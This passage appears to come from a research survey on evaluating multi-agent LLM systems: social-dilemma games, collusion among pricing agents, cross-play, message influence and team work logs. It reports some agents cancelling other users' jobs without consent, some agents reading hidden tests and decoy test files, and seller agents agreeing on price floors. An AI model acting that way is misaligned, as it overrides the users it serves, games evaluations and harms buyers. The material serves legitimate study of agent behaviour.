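Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, measured welfare efficiency in three dilemmas, each lasting 20 rounds. The first is the public goods game. The second is the threshold game, which they call the Collective Risk Dilemma, and its threshold is met if half the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a stock that regrows, and each takes either a restrained share or twice as much. If everyone takes the double share, the stock is gone after one round. Under the paper's growth rule, the stock lasts in the long run only if more than two-thirds of the players take the restrained share.

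They asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to design strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude, using four synonyms for each attitude. The same model then turned each strategy description into a Python program. There were 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. Each program receives the number of opponents that cooperated in each earlier round, but not which ones.

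To characterise each program's behaviour, the researchers tested it in every situation that could arise in a seven-round game with three opponents. Between zero and three opponents can cooperate in each round, which makes 5,461 possible histories. In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated in 68% of these situations, GPT's in 67% and Gemini's in 39%. Gemini's typical collective strategy was close to cooperating only if all three opponents had just done so, while for the other two models one cooperating opponent was roughly enough.

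These percentages mostly describe the last round, because 4,096 of the 5,461 histories end there. Selfish strategies nearly always defect in that round. Gemini's selfish strategies score only 14%, although they cooperate far more than the other models' selfish strategies in the earlier rounds.

Willis and colleagues then mixed collective and selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and plotted welfare against the share of programs with the collective attitude, which isn't the same as the share that cooperate. In the public goods game, welfare for Claude and GPT collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40%, while Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish. In the Collective Risk Dilemma, groups did best when about half the strategies were collective, because groups with larger shares contributed more than necessary. Gemini did well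 at harvesting in groups of four, but at 64 even its all-collective groups reached only 50% efficiency.

The last experiment simulated 512 users, who each choose a model and an attitude. In each generation they play four games in random groups, and each user then compares payoffs with one random peer and may copy that peer's choices. A higher-earning peer is more likely to be copied, much as in alpha-Rank, but users still copy an equally successful peer half the time. After 2,000 generations, welfare efficiency had settled at these levels. The first two columns of figures follow from the rules of the games:

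| Game | If nobody ever cooperates | If everyone always does | Result in groups of 4 | Result in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0% | 100% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 14% (4 players), 24% (64 players) | 71% (4 players), 75% (64 players) | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 0% | 95% | 91% | 15% |

The 23% for collective risk, though higher than the 4% for public goods, is about what a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. Such a group scores well above zero because the worst case in that game is for 31 players to contribute and just miss the threshold. All three results in large groups are therefore close to complete failure.

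In the common pool game, 84% of users had Gemini by the end, split almost evenly between the two attitudes, so the 91% there doesn't mean that collective attitudes won, either. It was that high because Gemini's selfish strategies do little damage in groups of four.

The results held when users played 16 games per generation instead of four, and larger groups still did worse under different settings for how strongly payoffs affected copying. However, part of the effect of group size comes from the rules. The public goods multiplier stays at 2, so for each coin they put in, contributors get back half a coin in a group of 4 but about 3% of a coin in a group of 64. Larger groups therefore face a harsher dilemma as well as a harder coordination problem, and this experiment can't separate the two.

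The binary actions and fixed strategies made the exhaustive tests and large groups possible, but they limit how far the results apply to live agents. Agents that share an API could each cut their usage by 10%, whereas players in these games must choose between restraint and taking double. The programs react to what others do, but only through rules written before the game. A live agent that saw the stock collapsing might rethink its plan, or propose a quota if it could send messages. It might also fail to carry out a sensible plan, like the models in the previous section that could calculate the right probabilities but not play them. The study therefore measures the strategies that models write down. Having live models play a sample of the same games would show how closely their behaviour matches those strategies.

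### One agent per user or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested live agents with tools. They compared teams in which each user has a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of API tokens that is too small for all their jobs. In another, four users want their code changes merged before a deadline that not all of them can meet. Both are scored as a percentage of the best achievable value:

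| Environment and model | One agent per user | One agent for everyone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget, Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% | 2.1 |
| Token budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% | 2.7 |
| Merge queue, Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% | 1.1 |
| Merge queue, Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% | 1.2 |

The agents in these teams could message each other. Without messages, the token-budget scores fell to 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

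The other two environments are scored on specific outcomes rather than total welfare. In a fully booked clinic, the score is how often an urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient is rebooked. In a personal assistant environment, where groups arrange shared meals or trips, the score is whether the final order or booking meets one particular user's request. Coordinators did better in both, and met the user's request about twice as often in the second.

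The last column of the table compares central control with separate decisions, so it resembles a price of anarchy. A true price of anarchy would compare the teams with the optimum, and the coordinator fell well short of the optimum. For Opus 5 on the token budget, the optimum is 3.3 times the team's score. That ratio is the product of two factors, about 1.6 for the coordinator's shortfall and about 2.1 for using separate agents instead of a coordinator.

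There is also no sign that the teams were in equilibrium, where each agent does the best it can for its user. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, and an agent that never acts does not help its user. In the assistant environment, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but it had the message in its context when it ordered in only 47–67% of cases. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, agents honoured the request in 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 46% when the researchers reran the episodes without the block. This suggests that the failures came more from missed messages than from conflicting interests.

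The ratio can fall below 1, which is impossible for a true price of anarchy. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams with stricter instructions about booking urgent patients and following up succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those instructions. A fair test would give both the same instructions.

Paliskara and colleagues therefore measured the overall loss in total value from using separate agents under particular prompts and tools. To find out how much of that loss comes from conflicting interests, researchers could add a team whose agents work separately but all see every user's request and are told to maximise total value. The difference in total value between this team and an ordinary one would estimate the combined loss from divided interests and divided information. The difference between this team and the coordinator would estimate the loss from working separately.

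Total value also leaves out how the group achieved it. On the token budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario. Users whose jobs were cancelled would probably not call that good cooperation, so a welfare score should be reported with a separate count of such actions.

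### The collusion index

When the agents are competing sellers, the best outcome for the group can be bad for everyone else. The collusion index measures how far sellers have moved from competition towards acting as a single monopolist:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what a seller earns in the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly profit is what each seller would earn if one owner set all the prices. The formula has the same form as welfare efficiency, but it counts only the sellers' profits and equals zero at the competitive profit instead of at the worst attainable total.

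Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, applied it to a Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices at the same time and buyers favour cheaper ones. Four sellers each pay 1 per unit. If all four charge the same price, Lee's demand formula gives these results:

| Price | Profit per seller | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 | 0.035 | −0.39 |
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.082 | 0 |
| 1.60 | 0.143 | 0.51 |
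| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.201 | 1 |
| 3.00 | 0.034 | −0.40 |

At 1.60, for example, the index is (0.143 − 0.0815)/(0.2011 − 0.0815), or 0.51. The first and last rows have almost the same index, although buyers pay close to cost in the first and three times the cost in the last. Profits are low at 3.00 because most buyers have left. A low index therefore doesn't prove that sellers compete, and Lee reports prices alongside it.

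The sellers were cheap models that could see one another's past prices but could not communicate. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds:

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

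GPT-5 nano's markets had the highest prices, although it looks like the most competitive model when judged by profit alone. Mixing models didn't reliably lower the index. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other experiments also found prices above the competitive level, but how far above depends heavily on the setup. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 sellers earned close to monopoly profits when the prompt stressed long-run profit. They earned less, though still more than competitive profits, when the prompt mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. A 2026 version of the paper found similar results with GPT-5.2.

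Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed how the models were deployed in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that set a price every round after reading the raw price history kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that instead chose a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, based on summaries of past results, moved towards competitive prices. A collusion index therefore describes the whole setup, including the prompt and the form of the history, not just the model.

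*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports price rises as percentages above the competitive level. Two patient sellers running on DeepSeek-R1 priced 22% above it. This fell to 10% when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. Three patient sellers reached 36%, four reached 11% and five reached 3%.

Such percentages are harder to compare across markets than the index, because the monopoly price varies too. In Lee's market, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four. If the same holds in the DeepSeek experiments, part of the rise from 22% to 36% could come from a larger gap between the competitive and monopoly prices rather than closer collusion.

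### Why high prices don't prove an agreement

In economic theory, sellers can sustain high prices without talking if each expects the others to punish a price cut. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others keep theirs raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for that round. If everyone then went back to the competitive price, that seller would lose about 0.12 per round, so two rounds of punishment would wipe out the gain.

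Claude and Gemini had the highest collusion indices, but their sellers rarely punished price cuts once their markets had settled. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. When different models shared a market, DeepSeek undercut the others and earned the most. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before seeing a rival's price. Their high prices therefore began as a model default and often lasted because the sellers stopped reacting. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although it earned them less than half the competitive profit.

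Simple algorithms can produce the same pattern. Bichler and colleagues tested UCB, a standard rule that learns only from a seller's own profits and so cannot respond directly to a rival's price cut. Two sellers using UCB still kept their prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling.

The evidence for punishment is somewhat better in the GPT-4 experiments. Fish and colleagues found that sellers tended to follow a rival's price cuts, although with the more collusive prompt they answered a ten-cent cut with a cut of only about one cent in the next round. The researchers also rewound games and replaced a seller's plans with a single sentence. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised the seller's next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The replacement also erased the seller's notes on what it had learned, so the sentence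 may not account for the whole effect. Still, this is much stronger evidence about motives than the prices themselves.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

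The messages are good evidence of an agreement, but the matching prices are weaker evidence, because competition also drives sellers to the same price, just above cost, if the products are identical. The agents may also have chosen the same price because they think alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. The post gives no profits or collusion index, so readers can't tell whether the agents matched at a competitive price or a high one. A better test would force one seller to undercut the others and record whether they cut their prices in response and later return to the old price.

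Messages alone aren't enough to show collusion either. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* put three buyers and three sellers in an auction with an optional chat channel, and had OpenAI's o3 rate the logs for illegality. Grok 4 scored 7 out of 10 or more in 75% of games, and GPT-4o in 23%. Many sellers openly proposed minimum prices, but the score doesn't measure whether they kept to those prices or made more money. A cartel whose members all cheat could therefore score high on illegality and near zero on the collusion index. The score also counts deals between a buyer and a seller, which in many markets would be ordinary bargaining.

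Prices are enough to measure harm to buyers, but showing that collusion emerged from the agents' interaction requires evidence that they responded to each other. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm buyers whatever reasoning produced them. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" broadly, for any above-competitive outcome that learning algorithms reach without human design, while Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

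### Collusion that looks like teamwork

For the sellers, perfect collusion solves a social dilemma. Each seller resists undercutting the others, the group earns the highest possible total, and in Lee's market all four sellers get equal shares. Welfare efficiency and equality would both be 1 if calculated for the sellers alone.

Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price raises the four sellers' combined profit by 0.48 per round, but it lowers consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay, by 0.66. Including the buyers therefore turns the gain into a loss of 0.18 per round.

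Dividing up a market is even easier to mistake for good coordination. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to make and divided the market without talking to each other. In the two-product version, each agent withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply. In a log, this would look like a sensible division of labour, and it would lower production costs, but it would leave each product with a single seller.

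The same log would be good news if it came from two agents on one company's production team. The difference is who else the agents affect, so an evaluation of agents that serve or trade with other people should report those people's payoffs next to the agents' own.

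## Testing whether agents respond to one another

Lee's pricing experiment showed that prices can stay high even when the sellers have stopped reacting to each other. To test whether agents respond to one another, researchers can swap an agent's partner, change a single message or action, or go through the log of who did what. Swapping partners is usually the least work because it needs only the final scores. Changing a message means rerunning an agent from a saved point, and a work log can contain thousands of messages and file edits.

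### Changing the partner

Take the version of the folder game in which a random draw decides which of two folders works and only one agent, the sender, sees the draw. The sender can leave its partner one of two marks, x or o. In team 1, x means folder A and o means folder B. Team 2 has the opposite convention. The table shows how often the handover succeeds:

| | Receiver from team 1 | Receiver from team 2 |
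|---|---|---|
| **Sender from team 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sender from team 2** | 0 | 1 |

Both teams score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, use the difference to judge whether agents can work with new partners:

gap = average self-play score − average cross-play score

Self-play scores are on the diagonal of the table and cross-play scores are off it, so the gap between them is 1. The gap also shows that the receivers act on the marks, because mixed pairs would still succeed half the time if the receivers ignored the marks.

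A gap of zero is harder to interpret. The agents may share a convention that works with any partner, or each may do its part without responding to the other, so a new partner makes no difference. The test is therefore informative only in a setting that needs coordination.

The test also requires more than two teams. If each team settles by chance on one of two equally likely conventions, two teams will have the same one half the time, and comparing only those two would show no gap. With eight teams, the chance that all agree is 1 in 128. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several separate values, so they trained eight copies of each version of their program.

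Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner without practice. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull a lever without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Programs trained in self-play settle on a 1-point lever, but two programs trained separately will pick the same one only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. New partners should choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

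Their training method, other-play, leads programs to this choice by pairing each one with a copy whose labels are shuffled. It maximises

average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ

where π is the program's strategy, J is the pair's score, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as renumbering the nine identical levers. A lever that pays 1 averages 0.11 on this measure, while the tenth lever still gets 0.9.

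Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints. The researchers trained 12 programs with each of four methods:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task, predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
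| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, so they don't indicate how well the programs would do with strangers. The rise from 2.52 to 22.07 isn't all due to other-play, because the prediction task helped even more.

Twenty people from a board game club then each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a strong self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. Yet the self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with programs that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Cross-play between agents trained the same way can therefore greatly overstate how well an agent works with unfamiliar partners.

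Wolski and colleagues tested how different the partners need to be. They trained 176 programs using 22 versions of other-play's code and dropped the 11 versions that did badly even in self-play. The remaining programs scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The small difference is reassuring when all developers use the same training method, but the test didn't include partners of another kind, such as people or another company's model.

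*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) comes closer to that case. It reports on game-playing programs written by coding agents that run on different models. Programs from different models mostly worked together, although some pairs did worse than the programs did in self-play. In Hanabi, a program written by Anthropic's Fable scored 14.87 with a bot that follows human players' conventions. When Fable had a description of those conventions, the score rose to 20.25, close to the bot's self-play score of 21.05. Most of the shortfall therefore came from not knowing the partner's conventions.

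The choice of partner mattered a great deal. OBL L4, another Hanabi program, had done about as well as Fable's with two other bots but scored only 5.19 with this one. (These scores count a game as zero if the team loses all its lives, whereas the human games above kept the points, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

### Joining an unfamiliar group

DeepMind's Melting Pot tests what happens when a newcomer joins an existing group and when interests partly conflict, which cross-play between pairs doesn't show. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 test scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expands the set to more than 250.

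The agents under test, called the focal population, can train in the environment without limit. In the test, they meet a background population of bots they have never encountered. When the focal agents are the majority, the test shows whether their way of cooperating still works with a few unfamiliar bots present. When they are the minority, it shows whether they can adopt the conventions of the group they have joined. The main score is the focal agents' average payoff.

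That score can reward bad behaviour. In the public goods game from the previous section, an agent grouped with three bots that always contribute can raise its score by free-riding, at the bots' expense. An evaluation therefore has to report the bots' average payoff alongside the agent's score. Agapiou and colleagues suggest this as a secondary measure and point out that harm to the bots may indicate how the agents would affect people. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question for language-model agents.

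### Changing one action

A new partner differs from the old one in many ways at once. To find out whether one particular action matters, a researcher can keep the situation the same and change only that action. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure the influence of one agent's action b on another agent as

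influence = Σ p(a | b, s) log₂ [p(a | b, s) / p(a | s)]

The sum is over the second agent's possible actions a, and s is the situation as that agent sees it. The term p(a | s) is the probability of a averaged over everything the first agent might have done. Influence is zero if the second agent would have behaved the same way whatever the first one did.

Suppose a reviewer agent approves half of all code changes and objects to the rest. A programmer agent merges 90% of the changes that the reviewer approves and 10% of the others, or 50% overall. The influence of an approval is

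0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

and an objection has the same influence. The average over the reviewer's actions is the mutual information between the two agents' choices in that situation.

If the reviewer approves 90% of changes instead, each approval has an influence of only 0.04 bits and each objection 1.79 bits. The average is 0.21 bits, although the programmer follows the reviewer just as closely as before. The average over a long run can therefore be low even when influence is high at a few moments. Jaques and colleagues found this pattern in their agents, whose influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps.

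Jaques and colleagues used the measure to train agents as well as to evaluate them. In two social dilemma games, agents that received an extra reward for influencing others achieved higher group payoffs. One agent learned to move only when going after an apple, so another agent could tell from its movements that there was food out of view. But influence may also be uncooperative, as the researchers acknowledge, and a threat would score just as well as a useful tip.

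### When a message makes no difference

The probabilities in the influence formula have to come from changing the action, because two agents can also match by following the same public signal, like the noticeboard in the first section. Suppose a public status board shows green or red equally often. One agent sends "go" on green and "wait" on red, and a second agent decides whether to deploy some software. In the log, the second agent's action agrees with the message 90% of the time. To find out whether it reads the message or the board, a researcher replaces the message with a coin toss:

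| | Second agent reads the message | Second agent reads the board |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys after a real "go" | 90% | 90% |
| Deploys after a real "wait" | 10% | 10% |
| Mutual information in the log | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Deploys after a random "go" | 90% | 50% |
| Deploys after a random "wait" | 10% | 50% |
| Mutual information with random messages | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

The two agents look identical until the message changes. For the agent that reads the board, randomising the messages changes nothing.

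*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) names two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does. Positive listening means that the messages change what another agent does. In the example, the first agent signals in both cases, but the second listens only if it reads the message.

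The researchers found signalling without listening in an experiment where two learning programs played games with random payoffs. Each program could send one of several symbols before acting. In games with two actions per player, the mutual information between a program's symbol and its own next action was 0.202 nats (about 0.29 bits), which looks like communication. The researchers then trained the programs again, replacing every symbol with a random one before the other program received it. The score was almost the same, 0.198, although neither program could have learned anything from the other's symbols.

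The symbol and the action matched because the same layers of the neural network produced both, whether or not any other program responded to the symbol. When the researchers used separate networks for the two, the score fell to 0.028. The same mistake is possible with language-model agents, because an agent writes its message and chooses its action from the same context. An agent that announces "I'll take the login page" and then works on the login page may not have affected any other agent.

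Lowe and colleagues propose a measure of listening called the causal influence of communication. It is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's action, computed by trying every possible message in one round of a game. Their published values are easy to misread because the minimum isn't zero. With four possible messages, the minimum is 1.386, so the agents' average of 1.408 means almost no influence. In 89% of games, the value was within 2% of the minimum.

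An analysis of logs can also miss real influence. Suppose an agent learns from a message whether its partner will work on the front end or the back end of a website. In half of the tasks it should join its partner, and in the other half it should work on the other part. The agent uses the message every time, but over all the tasks each message is followed equally often by each action. The mutual information between message and action is therefore zero in the combined log, although it is 1 bit within each type of task. Lowe and colleagues make this objection to instantaneous coordination, an earlier measure that also combines all rounds.

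This kind of test is fairly easy to run on language-model agents. A researcher can save everything in an agent's context just before it acts, swap one message, and sample the next action many times. With 100 samples for each of two messages, the margin of error on the difference is up to about 14 percentage points, so the test could miss a weak effect. The study of GPT-4 sellers used much the same approach when it replaced one sentence in their plans.

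The replacement message has to be plausible. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail when its messages are removed only because the input is unfamiliar, even if the messages contained nothing useful. A message from a different run is therefore a better substitute than a blank. The test also covers only the situation the researcher chose. An agent that ignores messages while it can see the status board might depend on them when the board is down. If the researcher samples only the next action, a message that changes what the agent does an hour later will seem to have no effect.

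One agent can strongly influence another without giving it useful information, for example by inventing a test result that the other believes. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, treats high causal influence as sufficient for communication, which seems too loose a standard. Researchers should also check the messages against what the sender saw.

*Tracing Coordination Dynamics in Multi-Turn LLM Discussions* analyses 7,500 simulated discussions, without such an intervention, in which language models labelled data together. It reports that groups converged in wording and meaning and that some agents had more influence than others. Agents may converge because they influence one another, but also because the same model tends towards the same answer. Changing what the apparently influential agents say would help to separate the two explanations.

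### Reading the work log

Agents that build something together leave a record of files and changes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on swarms of 10 to 80 agents that each had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The agents had their own virtual machines and shared a forum and a code repository. To add code to the main version, an agent had to propose a change that could then be merged. Anthropic tracked two measures:

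merged-change fraction = changes merged by the end / changes proposed

code sharing of an agent = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

Here w is the share of a file that the agent wrote, and the sums are over all files. An agent that wrote all of one file and half of another has a code-sharing score of (0 + 0.25)/1.5, or 0.17. An agent that works only in its own files scores 0, and one that makes only small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. A swarm's score is the median of its agents' scores.

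| Model | Merged changes | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Fell steeply from 10 to 80 agents; at 80, the swarms proposed 876 and 980 changes and closed few of them | Agents worked in the same files but their changes often conflicted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most changes merged, even with 80 agents | Very low; the median agent wrote nearly all of its own files |
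| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most changes merged, even with 80 agents | Relatively high |

Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged their changes often, but they avoided conflict by hardly working together. Ten agents building ten unrelated programs would also merge everything, so a high merge rate alone doesn't show coordination. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both merged often and worked on shared files. Changing the prompt to assign roles or name a chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so neither merging nor file sharing is a good indicator of the quality of the result.

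Low code sharing isn't always a fault, since human programmers also divide up files to avoid interfering with each other's work. The formula can also understate sharing, because it ignores file size. An agent that wrote half of a 2,000-line file and all of three 10-line files scores 0.07, although nearly all of its code is in the shared file. Weighted by lines of code, its score would be 0.49.

A more useful test is whether one agent's work depends on another's. *Who Is Helping Whom?* tests this in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare meals together. The paper describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what the action changes, so researchers can tell from the log when one player's action made another's possible. If one player chops an onion and another puts it in the pot, the second relied on the first. The study found that AI agents with high scores often had little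 of this interdependence with their human partners. A similar check for the fantasy games would count how often one agent's code calls functions that another agent wrote.

In *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a version of the game for language-model agents, each agent has different actions and works in a separate area, so neither can finish the task alone. Completing it therefore shows that the agents exchanged something, but not that they did so efficiently. *Beyond Task Success*, an ICML 2026 study, added kitchens in which either agent could do the whole job. In these kitchens, cooperation is optional and is useful because it makes the work more efficient.

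Across three model families, high success rates often came with redundant actions, delayed or unanswered requests, and corrections from the software that checks each move. Results also depended heavily on which model took which role. Prompts that encouraged agents to think about their partner's state of mind improved some measures but didn't reliably prevent these failures.

### Messages and files as a network

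In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote small Python programs. They turned each run into a network whose nodes are agents and files, and whose links are timestamped messages, file writes and file reads. Including files matters because an agent can coordinate by writing a specification once for everyone to read, which a count of messages would miss.

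The agents worked in teams on two kinds of task. In the distributed task, each agent held part of a specification and the team had to piece it together. In the chained task, each agent wrote one or more steps of a process, and neighbouring steps had to fit together. Most teams had up to eight agents, and some had sixteen.

In one set of distributed-task runs, teams of two, four and eight agents all succeeded ten times out of ten, but their average number of messages rose from 6.1 to 28.5 to 71.3. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference. The number of possible sender–receiver pairs rose even faster, from 2 to 56, so messages per pair fell from about 3 to 1.3. Much of the growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time, usually early in the run. On a longer chained task, messages levelled off at about 47 for both eight and sixteen agents, as the larger teams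 switched from individual messages to broadcasts.

Who talked to whom depended on the task. In groups of eight, each agent stayed in contact with an average of 5.5 of the other seven on the distributed task and 3.0 on the chained one. Telling one agent it was the coordinator produced no central hub in either task and didn't reliably raise success rates. A prompt that assigns a role is therefore poor evidence that the team is organised around that role.

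An agent that sends many messages isn't necessarily useful. The distributed task had only four parts, so four agents in each team of eight had nothing to contribute. Those agents sent 62% of the messages, mostly because they had to ask the others for everything.

The clearest failure came from an invoice calculation with eight steps. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten because they didn't settle whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end. One agent was instructed to pass the tax on unrounded, and the next was instructed to round everything at the end. In smaller teams, a single agent had both instructions. The teams of eight discussed rounding in every run, so a log of agents discussing a problem is not evidence that they solved it.

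Some of the logged activity had nothing to do with teamwork. Teams of eight averaged 38.8 file reads on the distributed task, but only about 15 were of the team's own files. Most of the others were of the reference solution, the hidden tests and files from other runs. The researchers then ran 244 more runs with decoys in place of the hidden material, and an agent opened the decoy test file in 80% of them. The finding about coordinators still held, but anyone who counts file reads as coordination should first check which files the agents opened.

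Repeating the experiment gave very different results for some setups. With the same model and prompts, one setup averaged 31.4 messages per run in one session and 2.0 in another. Results on the chained task varied much less, probably because it leaves agents fewer ways to organise themselves. Even a single batch of runs can therefore be a poor guide to how a team usually coordinates. This is also a reason to be careful with small differences between the game-building swarms.

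### Groups that talk and still fail

A comparison with one agent that has all the information shows how much a team loses by having to communicate. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, split the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents. The simplest problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, only require agents to combine their partial results. In the hardest, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other. Three models and three ways of communicating gave 1,620 experiments. The researchers calculated

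relative coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / success rate of one agent with all the data)

On the hardest problems, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent given all the data for a team of two succeeded 80% of the time, while two agents with half the data each succeeded 41% of the time. The coordination cost is 1 − 41/80, or 49%. For the simplest problems, it was 15%. With 50 agents, the coordination cost on the hardest problems was 100% because no team succeeded. The amount of data grows with the team, and a single agent given the data for 50 agents succeeded only 27% of the time. If we compared only the teams' success rates, we would attribute the effect of the extra data to coordination too.

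The best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 37% of experiments. All three are open-weight models from 2025, so newer ones may well do better, but the measures apply to any model.

Silo-Bench also measures communication density, the number of messages divided by the number of ordered pairs of agents. DeepSeek's density fell from 2.80 with two agents to 0.14 with a hundred, and Silo-Bench concludes that agents communicate less just when they need to communicate more. The fall in density alone doesn't show this, because a large group can complete some tasks at a low density. To find the largest of all their numbers, 99 agents can each report to the hundredth and get one reply. That takes 198 messages among 9,900 ordered pairs, a density of 0.02, which is one-seventh of DeepSeek's. Researchers should therefore compare density with what the task requires.

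They also argue that agents exchange information well and fail mainly when they have to combine it. Their own classification of the logs only partly supports this. In 29% of the classified runs, agents had received all the data and still made a calculation error. But in 37%, agents answered before they had heard from enough others. In one of these runs, an agent had contacted only 28 of 100 agents. It may have judged poorly when to stop, but it also lacked the information it needed.

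Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment tests whether groups bring out what only one member knows. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. Suppose all four know three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Each agent sees A ahead by three to one, but together they have four points for B and three for A. The group can find the better candidate only if its members share their private facts and take each other's seriously. (Information that exists only in such a combination is related to synergy.)

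Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the lower scores suggest that the facts every agent had led these groups towards the wrong option. By the Silo-Bench formula, the coordination cost is roughly 15% for Mythos 5 and 64–83% for the others.

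These scores don't show whether agents withheld their private facts or shared them and were ignored. The discussion log would show which facts came up. A researcher could then add a fact that no agent mentioned and see whether the votes change. If they do, the group's problem is that agents don't share what they know. Otherwise, the problem is that agents don't take in what is shared.

Listening more to other agents can lead to worse decisions if some of them are unreliable. In another experiment, Anthropic gave an agent reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning, but could detect the lies because the reports overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' share of correct route choices fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. A model that trusted every report more might do better on hidden profiles but worse on this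 test. Mythos 5 did well on both, so its hidden-profile score probably isn't just due to gullibility.

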